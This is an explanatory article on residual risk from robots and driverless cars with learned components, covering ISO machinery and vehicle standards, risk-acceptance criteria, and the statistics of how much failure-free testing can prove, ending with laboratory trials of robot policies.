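# Residual risk from AI-enabled machines that work near people

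## What residual risk means for machines that share space with people

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after people have applied safety measures to a machine. Engineers have dealt with it for decades in presses, saws and fenced-off robot arms. Many newer machines, such as warehouse robots, humanoids and driverless cars, use software that learned its behaviour from data. They work in aisles, shops and streets where people come and go.

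For example, a mobile robot might carry goods along a warehouse aisle. Its camera feeds a neural network trained on labelled images to detect people, pallets and shelving, and the robot steers around whatever the network detects. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The robot also has a laser scanner low on its chassis, connected to the brakes. If anything comes within a set distance, such as a worker stepping out from between two racks, the robot stops regardless of what the network detects. The scanner is a separate safeguard, meaning a protective function that does not rely on the learned component.

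The terms for describing what might happen next come largely from ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The edition now in force, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and a hazard as a potential source of harm, which here is a heavy moving object. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. ISO distinguishes the risk left when the designer has finished from the risk the worker in the aisle faces, which is what remains after the organisation using the machine has added its own measures, such as marked lanes, supervision and training.

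For driverless vehicles, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) turns this definition into a sum over situations:

risk = Σ (how often a situation occurs × probability of a crash in it × severity of the crash)

The same calculation works for the warehouse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot passes a standing worker 10,000 times a year and has a one in ten million chance of hitting the person each time. It also passes a worker crouched behind a pallet 20 times a year, with a one in a thousand chance of a collision each time. The expected collisions are 0.001 a year from the first situation and 0.02 from the second. The rare situation contributes twenty times as much risk as the common one, and rare situations also have the least training and test data. Many machine builders never do this arithmetic. ISO's *Safety of machinery*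 (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, says that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate because data or resources are lacking. It also warns designers against treating a lack of past accidents as a sign of low risk.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, defines residual risk much as ISO 12100 does but defines a hazard more narrowly. Koopman and Widen (2024) set out its definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. A hazard must come from malfunctioning behaviour, which is either a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent.

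Learned components don't fit that last definition well. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, give the example of a system whose training data included too few people dressed in yellow. It might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. An inspection of the parts would find no fault, because the problem comes from a difference between the situations the system was trained on and those in which it is used, which researchers call distribution shift. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases by extending the idea of a hazard to dangerous behaviour that results from an incomplete specification or the system's technical limits.

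ISO 12100 never had this gap, since it counts any potential source of harm as a hazard. Its draft revision now mentions artificial intelligence, and lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among the reasons a machine may malfunction. That phrase suits software that keeps learning after delivery, but it fits the yellow-clothing case much less well, because the network there may not change after delivery. A more relevant item in the draft has designers consider limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used in training.

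### The machines and their learned parts

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, covers factory and warehouse robots. A conventional robot arm works behind fences or other safeguards, while a collaborative application has an arm interact directly with workers. Industrial mobile robots navigate a workplace without a driver, and some carry an arm. A robot's size is a poor guide to its danger. OSHA cautions that even robots able to lift only 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. For example, a small arm might hold a blade.

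Humanoid robots, pavement delivery robots and driverless cars pose the same problem in less orderly places. In all these machines, perception is the part most often learned. Developers of driverless cars also train software to predict what other road users will do and, increasingly, to choose the path. In some newer robot arms and humanoids, a single neural network turns camera images and an instruction directly into joint movements. Motor controllers, emergency stops, speed limiters and the scanners that trigger a protective stop are usually still conventionally engineered.

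How much protection a separate safeguard can provide depends on the machine. A slow wheeled robot can nearly always stop safely, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, and a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new danger. Koopman and Widen point to San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, some involving vehicles that had stopped because they could not handle a situation. Under ISO 12100 and ISO 26262, a delayed fire engine is not in itself a harm. Koopman and Widen would expand the definition of risk to include such losses, as well as patterns of loss that fall on particular groups.

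Each machine has an operating domain, which is the set of places, tasks and conditions its makers intend it to work in. For the warehouse robot this might be dry indoor floors, aisles above a certain width and staff who know the site. With older machines, a human operator was often responsible for staying within these limits. A driverless machine has to detect for itself that it has left its domain, which is hard for a learned component if the relevant feature was missing from its training data.

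### The order in which designers reduce risk

Machine safety has a fixed order of work, which ISO calls the three-step method. The draft revision spells it out.

The designer first reduces risk without adding any devices, by making the machine lighter and slower, rounding its edges and keeping gaps too small to trap a hand. A 400-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 450 joules of kinetic energy. At half that speed it has about 112 joules, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. This is the only step that can remove a hazard altogether, and its effects tend to last because people can't switch off physical properties such as low weight.

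The second step is to add guards and protective functions, such as a fence or the warehouse robot's scanner, for the hazards that design could not remove or sufficiently reduce. These measures can fail, and people can defeat them. ISO asks designers to consider why someone might do so, for instance because a safeguard slows production. If the scanner halts the robot every time a picker walks by, the shift manager has a reason to shrink the protective zone.

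Information for users is the third and last step. The manufacturer describes the risks that remain and sets out safe working practices, the training people need and any protective equipment. For the warehouse robot, this could include a warning that the scanner sees only a thin horizontal slice of the aisle and may miss a load that overhangs it. Under the draft, such information must not replace design or safeguarding that the manufacturer should have done properly, because a warning reduces risk only if somebody reads it and changes what they do. ISO also tells designers to allow for training and protective equipment being less reliable than proven technical measures.

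Disclosure therefore comes last. It is necessary, because the organisation using a machine cannot manage a danger it does not know about, but it does not change how the machine behaves. Machines with learned components rely on disclosure more than older machinery did. If the maker cannot list the situations in which a vision system fails, it has less information for the first two steps and cannot make the warning very specific.

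### Who accepts the risk and who bears it

The manufacturer builds the robot. An integrator adapts it to a particular task by adding grippers, sensors, software and safeguards, and must assess the risks of that application. The deployer is the organisation that uses the machine, such as an employer or a robotaxi operator (ISO calls it the "user"). Workers operate, maintain or work beside the machine. A bystander is a person near the machine who neither operates it nor chose to be near it.

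One firm can hold more than one of these roles. OSHA notes that an employer that integrates its own robots takes on the integrator's duties, and under the ISO draft, a user who makes safety-relevant modifications can count as a designer. The three-step method gives most of the work to the manufacturer and the integrator, and the risk that remains passes to the employer. OSHA expects the employer to make sure the application passes acceptance tests on site before start-up and to keep it in that state afterward, which includes checking that nobody has changed the safety settings.

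The people who accept the residual risk are mostly not the people who could be injured. A manufacturer accepts some risk when it decides that a design is good enough to sell, and the deployer accepts more by switching the machine on. For road vehicles, a regulator may also have to agree. Those who could be injured include warehouse pickers, night-shift cleaners and children on the pavement. OSHA recommends that workers take part in the integrator's risk assessment, but passing pedestrians have no similar way to contribute. The ISO draft tells designers to consider people who know very little about the machine, including visitors and children, but these people still depend on the designers to foresee the danger.

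### How much risk is acceptable

Engineering standards allow some residual risk, and so, for the most part, does the law. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a basic principle of ISO 26262 is that eliminating all risk is not practically possible. ISO 12100 aims for the greatest practicable risk reduction and has designers weigh safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost. A warehouse robot, for example, has to move to deliver goods, even though moving creates some risk of hitting someone.

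In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) separate absolute notions of safety, which allow no risk, from relative notions, which allow risk below some limit. The UN and EU driving rules they examined are relative, treating risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "acceptably safe" standard, at least equal to careful and competent human drivers. German rules are less consistent. One passage measures danger against the general risk of local traffic, while under another, authorities revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Nolte and colleagues observe that this kind of wording, read literally, would prohibit driverless vehicles altogether.

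International rules for autonomous driving have since defined acceptable risk relative to human drivers. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The January draft required automated driving systems to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

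"Unreasonable" still needs a test. Four acceptance rules recur in the literature, and ISO 21448 lists all of them:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the maker goes on reducing risk until further measures would cost far more than the safety they add.
- No worse than an existing system (GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*): a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in use.
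- Positive risk balance: the machine must cause less injury and death than people doing the same job, such as human drivers.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM): the risk a new system adds for any individual must stay small beside the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

These criteria can give different answers about the same robot. If the warehouse robot replaces forklift trucks that injured several people a year, it may easily pass as no worse than what came before. ALARP could still require a second scanner if the scanner is cheap and covers a blind spot. MEM concerns the risk to each individual, so a low average risk across the site would not justify a high risk to the one picker who spends every shift in the robot's path.

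Applying a rule also requires a benchmark. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions under human driving, B = M / A, where M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of such collisions that year. If a country's traffic covered 700 billion kilometres and had 350,000 rear-end collisions, B would be 2 million kilometres, and the system could brake for no reason at most once in that distance. A safety factor can make the limit stricter. The benchmark is approximate. It is too strict in that most false braking harms nobody, but too lenient in that the system will not prevent every collision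 that human drivers cause. Showing that a real system meets such a limit takes a great deal of driving.

Positive risk balance has the most intuitive appeal of the four, and Koopman and Widen say it was the main criterion that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise used in public. They object to relying on it alone, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to establish and partly because a total doesn't show who gets hurt. In their hypothetical case, road deaths fall by half, which is a strongly positive balance, but pedestrian deaths double. If 20 of every 100 people killed had been pedestrians, the new figure would be 40 out of 50. US regulators have not historically relied on risk balance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looks for defects that it can tie to a pattern of harm, so a fleet with a good overall record can still face a recall.

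In machinery, the dispute is over whether "acceptable" should appear in the definitions at all. The draft revision of ISO 12100 introduces the term "tolerable risk", a level that people accept in a given context under current social values, with legal requirements as the minimum. *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides published by the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, reports France's objection that manufacturers could take the new term as permission to keep risks they could have reduced. Two drafts received negative votes, and *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, opened another to public enquiry until 14 September 2026. The French worry has some basis in the 2025 text, which keeps the old aim of reducing risk as far as practicable but also lets the designer stop once risk is tolerable. These two instructions conflict when a warehouse robot's risk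 is already tolerable but a second scanner would make it safer.

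## How much a finite number of tests can prove

If an emergency braking system is allowed to brake for no reason at most once per 2 million kilometres, it has to drive about 6 million kilometres without doing so before its maker can claim with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. The factor of three comes from a short derivation that applies to robots, cars and aircraft software.

### The zero-failure test

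Suppose that injuries happen at random, at an average rate of R per hour. If the rate is constant and the injuries are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k injuries in T hours:

P(k) = e^(−RT) × (RT)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−RT). Let A be the highest acceptable rate. A robot exactly at the limit gets through T hours without an injury with probability e^(−AT), and a worse robot has a smaller chance. The tester decides on α, the largest acceptable chance of passing a robot that is too dangerous, and sets e^(−AT) = α. Solving for T gives the length of the test:

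T = −ln(α) / A

ISO 21448 uses the formula T = −ln(α)/A to turn an acceptable rate of harm, A, into a validation target of T test hours without an injury. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so T is about 3/A, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. Conversely, after T hours without an injury, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 3/T.

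Suppose a warehouse operator will accept at most one serious injury per 10 million robot-hours. To test whether its robots meet that limit, the operator would need to run them for about 30 million hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day accumulate 730,000 hours a year, so the test would take them about 41 years. A thousand robots would need about four years, but putting that many to work among people would in effect mean releasing the product before the test was finished.

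Robots that are safer than required can often fail this test. One that is twice as safe as required still has a 78% chance of seriously injuring somebody during the 30 million hours, and so of failing. For one that is ten times as safe, the chance is 26%. The tester can reduce these chances by allowing one injury, but the test then has to be longer. Solving e^(−AT) × (1 + AT) = 0.05 gives AT = 4.74, or about 47 million hours, which would take the same fleet 65 years. The robot that is ten times as safe as required would then pass 92% of the time instead of 74%.

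The tester has to choose between these two tests in advance. If the tester plans for 30 million hours, sees an injury and then extends the test to 47 million, the robot gets a second chance to pass. This raises the probability that a robot exactly at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%, so Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions. They also warn against reading too much into a pass. The test limits how often a bad system passes by luck, but a pass doesn't show that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

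ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level, and its example uses 67%. At that level, the braking system would need about 2.2 million kilometres of testing instead of 6 million, but one in three systems exactly at the limit would pass.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because the usual requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The two NASA researchers worked out how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

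| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 1 billion hours (114,000 years) |
| 100 | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours (114 years) |

They add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and that one failure is too few for a reliable verdict.

Programmers normally fix the faults they find, and reliability-growth models extrapolate from the improvement by fitting a curve to the failure rate after each fix. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve for a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement corresponds to a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the curve, the program would meet this requirement once programmers had removed 23 faults, but the last of these would take about 340,000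 years to appear. Across the six programs in the data set, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, even if the curve continued to hold at failure rates too low to observe.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability grows more slowly as testing continues. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. In their example, a command and control system, testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold.

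They also asked what a record with no failures at all can tell an observer. Let λ be the unknown failure rate and t₀ the length of the failure-free test. An observer with no other information treats every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand, which statisticians call a flat prior. At a given λ, the chance of surviving the test is e^(−λt₀), so by Bayes's theorem the observer's belief about λ afterwards has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

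∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t), integrating λ from zero to infinity

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. On this reasoning, a robot fleet that has worked a million hours without hurting anyone has a 1 in 2 chance of working another million hours without hurting anyone, and a 1 in 11 chance of doing so for another ten million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, since engineers have reasons to expect a carefully designed system to be safe. But then most of the confidence in the system has to come from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of their examples, the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. To conclude that the system met the requirement, the observer had to believe before the test that its chance of surviving a million hours was at least 46%. A developer's good record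 also provides limited assurance. If a method has produced ten sufficiently safe products out of ten, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that the next product is safe enough is 11/12.

Some later writers concluded that testing can never support a claim better than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any such limit when they looked back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). What testing can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. The warehouse limit of one serious injury per 10 million hours is a hundred times less strict than the aviation requirement, but it is still too strict to verify in practice by testing a fleet of 100 robots.

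The best-known calculation for cars is by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They took human-driven traffic in the United States in 2013 as the benchmark and asked how far driverless cars would have to go to support three different claims at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
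|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The distance in the second row is so long because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. The figures in the last row allow a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Allowing a 50% chance reduces the distance for deaths to 5 billion miles. The distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so proving a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. The benchmark also changes. US traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million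 miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

How much a test can prove also depends on which outcome it measures. A company can drive 1.6 million miles before release, and if its cars have no crashes, it can make a sound claim about crashes but not the corresponding claim about deaths. To estimate deaths from crashes, it has to assume what fraction of crashes would be fatal, and that fraction may be different for driverless cars than for human drivers.

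In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years needed to drive the 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because nobody is limited to 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and commercial robotaxi fleets do gather mileage much faster than the test fleets of 2016. But 100,000 cars on public roads would already be in use, and if they were worse than human drivers, people would die while the evidence was being gathered. The objection therefore doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, which is about proving safety before release.

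### What the formula assumes

These calculations assume a constant rate, independent events, tests that resemble use and software that doesn't change. A real warehouse strains all four.

If the operator takes on untrained temporary staff every December, the injury rate will probably rise that month, and a test that runs from February to October will give too low a figure for the year. Robots that share a neural network also share its blind spots, so their accidents are not independent. If a contractor's staff arrive in uniforms that the network doesn't recognise, several robots may hit people in the same week. Before such a change, a hundred robots in the same aisles keep meeting the same people and shelves, so their 730,000 hours a year provide less information than 730,000 independent hours would.

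A test's resemblance to actual use matters most where risk is concentrated in rare situations. In the earlier warehouse example, workers crouched behind pallets accounted for about 95% of the expected collisions. If nobody crouches behind a pallet at the test site, the test will miss that share of the risk, however long it runs. Conditions in laboratory trials differ from those in actual use in many ways.

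In an exchange that Jones quotes, Strigini agrees that the assumptions are "normally wrong" but defends the calculation as a best case. If the hours are too few to support a claim even when all of them count in full, the claim is too strong.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Suppose the 100 robots receive a newly trained network every month, so the count of injury-free hours restarts each month. Each version works about 61,000 hours. If no one is injured in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is one per 20,000 hours, nearly 500 times the acceptable rate.

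The earlier months can also count only if the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure. Retraining makes this even harder, because it can change a network's response to every image, including those it used to handle well. A version that has learned to recognise yellow jackets may have become worse at recognising people on ladders.

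*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how much old evidence an assessor can safely keep when a machine's operating conditions change. Assessors often keep all of it or none. In the paper's example, a driverless car that has operated in a city through the winter will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

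The software stays the same in this example, with updates left for later work. The 90% figure would be hard to justify for a retrained network. Weather and traffic records can show that summer has fewer dangerous conditions, but no equivalent record shows how two versions of a network differ.

Manufacturers can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying old sensor recordings through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common in the car industry, and it can replace a new round of driving if the manufacturer has validated the replay and changed only the software. If the manufacturer installs a new camera or moves the existing one, the old recordings no longer match what the software will receive. Replay also works poorly when the outcome depends on how people react. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical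 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to model what would have happened without braking, and the model may be wrong.

### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing the distance a vehicle has to drive in testing. They found that none was both fully worked out and widely accepted, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They describe their ratings as subjective, but their reasons apply well to the warehouse robot. The simplest of the ten is to lower the confidence level, which shortens the test but makes it more likely that a dangerous system will pass.

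A more promising approach is to split the hazard into steps. Usually, nobody gets hurt when a robot fails to detect a person. Suppose the person is in the robot's path in one in ten missed detections, fails to get out of the way in one in five of those cases, and is seriously injured in one in twenty of the resulting collisions. Then only one missed detection in a thousand causes a serious injury, so the acceptable rate of missed detections is a thousand times the acceptable rate of serious injuries. This reduces the required test from 30 million hours to 30,000, which the 100 robots can complete in 15 days.

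This saving depends on the accuracy of the three fractions. If one collision in five causes a serious injury instead of the assumed one in twenty, a fleet could have an acceptable rate of missed detections and still seriously injure people at four times the acceptable rate. The usual calculation attaches no confidence level to the fractions. The tester also needs a way to notice every missed detection, including the harmless ones.

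Engineers can similarly split the dangerous behaviour itself into steps. An emergency braking system, for example, first predicts a collision and then decides whether to brake. False predictions are more common than false braking, so a short test can measure them, and a separate study can estimate how often a false prediction leads to braking. Betschinske and colleagues consider this line of research particularly valuable because engineers also learn from it how the system fails. If the second estimate comes from an older version of the system, engineers have no established way to correct it for the new one.

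Redundancy could reduce the testing needed even more. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, a figure that engineers could support by testing each program separately. Without independence, the calculation is almost useless. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Independence is also hard to establish by testing. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

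The warehouse robot's camera and laser scanner differ more than two programs written to the same specification do, but steam or dust can affect both. Before multiplying their failure rates, the manufacturer would have to look for such common causes of failure and show that they are rare enough.

Sequential tests let the tester check the evidence as it comes in and stop when it favours one conclusion strongly enough. The tester need not start over after an injury, but these tests do little to reduce the minimum test distance. With α at 1%, Betschinske and colleagues calculate that a sequential test can require less distance than a zero-failure test only if the tester accepts a more than roughly 92% chance of failing a system that is better than required. The researchers also found that a published method reached shorter distances by giving up the guarantee that systems falling short would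 rarely pass.

Bayesian methods let the tester include knowledge from before the test. The flat prior gives the same 3/A as the standard formula, but Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near zero. Using Jeffreys' prior cuts the robot test from 30 million hours to about 19 million without any new fact about the robot. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that choosing a Bayesian method does not by itself justify a shorter test, and they recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into numbers.

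Conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the winter and summer example, addresses part of this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them is least favourable to the system. Suppose an assessor is θ sure that the robot's injury rate is no higher than ε, a value well below the limit A. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly ε with probability θ and only just above A otherwise. After T hours without an injury, the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the limit is

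C = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−AT))

Let ε be one injury per 100 million hours, ten times lower than the requirement allows. An assessor who starts out 90% sure the machine is that safe needs about 8 million hours of testing to reach 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 33 million, slightly more than the plain formula gives. Prior engineering evidence can therefore shorten testing by decades, but only if it is strong. The assessor has to justify the 90% with evidence from outside the test.

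The method also depends on what the test logs record. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that an assessor who uses such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

Extreme-value methods estimate the collision rate from near misses. The tester records how close the robot comes to each person, fits a statistical distribution to the closest encounters and extrapolates to a distance of zero. Betschinske and colleagues report that researchers who tried this on driving data obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than the standard test needs, but the results depended on how they measured closeness. Extrapolation also assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss, which is a problem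 for software. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, without the gradual build-up of stress that precedes many mechanical failures. A robot that keeps well away from everyone it detects may therefore have no near misses before it hits someone it fails to detect.

Simulation provides by far the most test exposure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles and simulated more than 10 billion. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing shifts the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that judges its results are correct. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings too inaccurate for simulation to replace real-world testing completely.

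Scenario-based testing concentrates on situations that matter, in simulation or on a test track. If a robot meets a crouching worker 20 times a year, staging 10,000 such encounters with a dummy gives as much experience of that situation as 500 years of normal work. The tester then puts the measured collision rates into the sum over situations given earlier. Some researchers propose driving test cars mainly on difficult routes and correcting for the bias afterwards, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had shown how to correct for it on real roads.

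Few methods test for known dangers better than staged scenarios, but testers can't stage a scenario that nobody has thought of. Betschinske and colleagues also found no accepted threshold for how much of the operating domain the scenarios have to cover. Testers often assume that if a system copes with a person at two metres and at three, it will cope at two and a half, but Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this doesn't hold in general.

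### Using machines before anyone can prove them safe

An upper bound from testing can be far above the true rate. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers tests that show only that each critical aircraft system fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that bound would allow up to 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Airliners actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes.

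Bishop argues that software does not have to be shown to be ultra-reliable before use, because its makers can remove a fault once it has caused a failure. Suppose the software contains N dangerous faults, each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix, and each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc. If the operator grounds the whole fleet during each repair, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is at most

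N × p_acc / p_fix

The failure rate does not appear in this expression, so nobody has to prove that it is extremely low. In Bishop's aviation example, there is one fault, a 10% chance of repairing it after each failure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident, so the expected totals are ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles, but the average accident rate over five years of sales is still almost a hundred times lower than without repairs.

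The argument is weaker for machines that work near people. Pilots and backup systems can prevent a software failure from causing a crash, but a robot that fails to detect a worker may have only its scanner to prevent an injury. If one failure in ten injures somebody, the same formula gives one expected injury instead of 0.01. Bishop also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, and the model requires an estimate of the number of dangerous faults. Both make more sense for coding errors than for a neural network whose weaknesses have no clear boundaries. Bishop acknowledges that people near the first machines can face a higher risk even when the average is low. Regulators did not accept this kind of argument at the time.

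Operators can limit the early risk by starting with a few machines and adding more as the machines in use build up a record of safe operation. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others that combines this staged release with conservative Bayesian inference, so that the fleet grows only as fast as the evidence supports.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, considers what happens when a safety claim proves wrong. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models meet a claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, while 10% are much worse, at 10⁻². For a passenger who knows nothing else about a new model, the risk is

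0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Tightening the claim to 10⁻⁹ would barely change the risk, but raising the share of correct claims from 90% to 99% would cut it tenfold. Accident-free flights reduce the risk quickly at first, because a model with an accident rate of 10⁻² per flight rarely completes many flights without an accident. On these figures, 500 accident-free flights would reduce the risk on the next flight to about 7 in a million.

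Strigini therefore sees value in backup claims, weaker claims that should hold even if the main one fails. If engineers could be certain that even a model that misses its target has an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the risk on the first flight would fall from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵. For the warehouse robot, the scanner and a low speed limit could support such a claim, since neither relies on the network. It would still need its own evidence that the scanner detects people in time and that the robot stops before it reaches them.

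## Laboratory trials of learned robots and of separate safeguards

Laboratory trials of learned robots mostly record whether the robot finished its task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. This measures safety only indirectly, because a robot can drop the cup without hurting anyone or shelve it correctly after knocking somebody's arm. But the testers control the conditions and count every attempt, so the trials show how a learned component performs when its surroundings change.

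### Counting successes on real robots

In a typical trial, a tester lays out some objects, starts the robot's policy (the learned program that turns camera images into movements) and marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure test, with attempts in place of hours. If each attempt fails with probability ε, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − ε)^N. For N = 50, this chance is 5% when ε is 0.058. A robot that succeeds in all 50 trials may therefore have a failure rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that packs 200 items a shift would fail about 12 times.

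Results that include some failures are no more precise. A policy that succeeds 45 times out of 50 has a measured success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Testers could not reliably distinguish it from a policy that succeeded 40 times out of 50.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is an example of a careful hardware study. The researchers ran nearly 2,700 attempts on real robots and rechecked about 27% of them to estimate how often the recorded answers were wrong. They plotted the full range of plausible success rates for each policy and used stricter tests when comparing several policies at once. Five policies make ten pairs, so if each comparison had a 5% chance of finding a difference that did not exist, the chance of at least one such error could reach about 40%.

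Most hardware studies are smaller. According to *X2Real* (2026), the number of available robots and test sites still limits them. There are also many possible conditions to test, since ten settings for each of seven factors, such as lighting and camera position, give ten million combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports 2,331 real attempts on only three tasks, varying three factors. The researchers used a statistical model to choose each new set-up according to how much it would reveal, which typically saved at least 20% to 40% of the trials that random testing would need. That saving is useful but small compared with the number of possible combinations.

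### Changing the camera, the objects and the wording

Simulation lets researchers vary conditions thousands of times. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) adds controlled changes in object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Under modest changes, success rates fell from 95% to below 30%. The models were most sensitive to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but further experiments showed that the models often ignored the instruction altogether.

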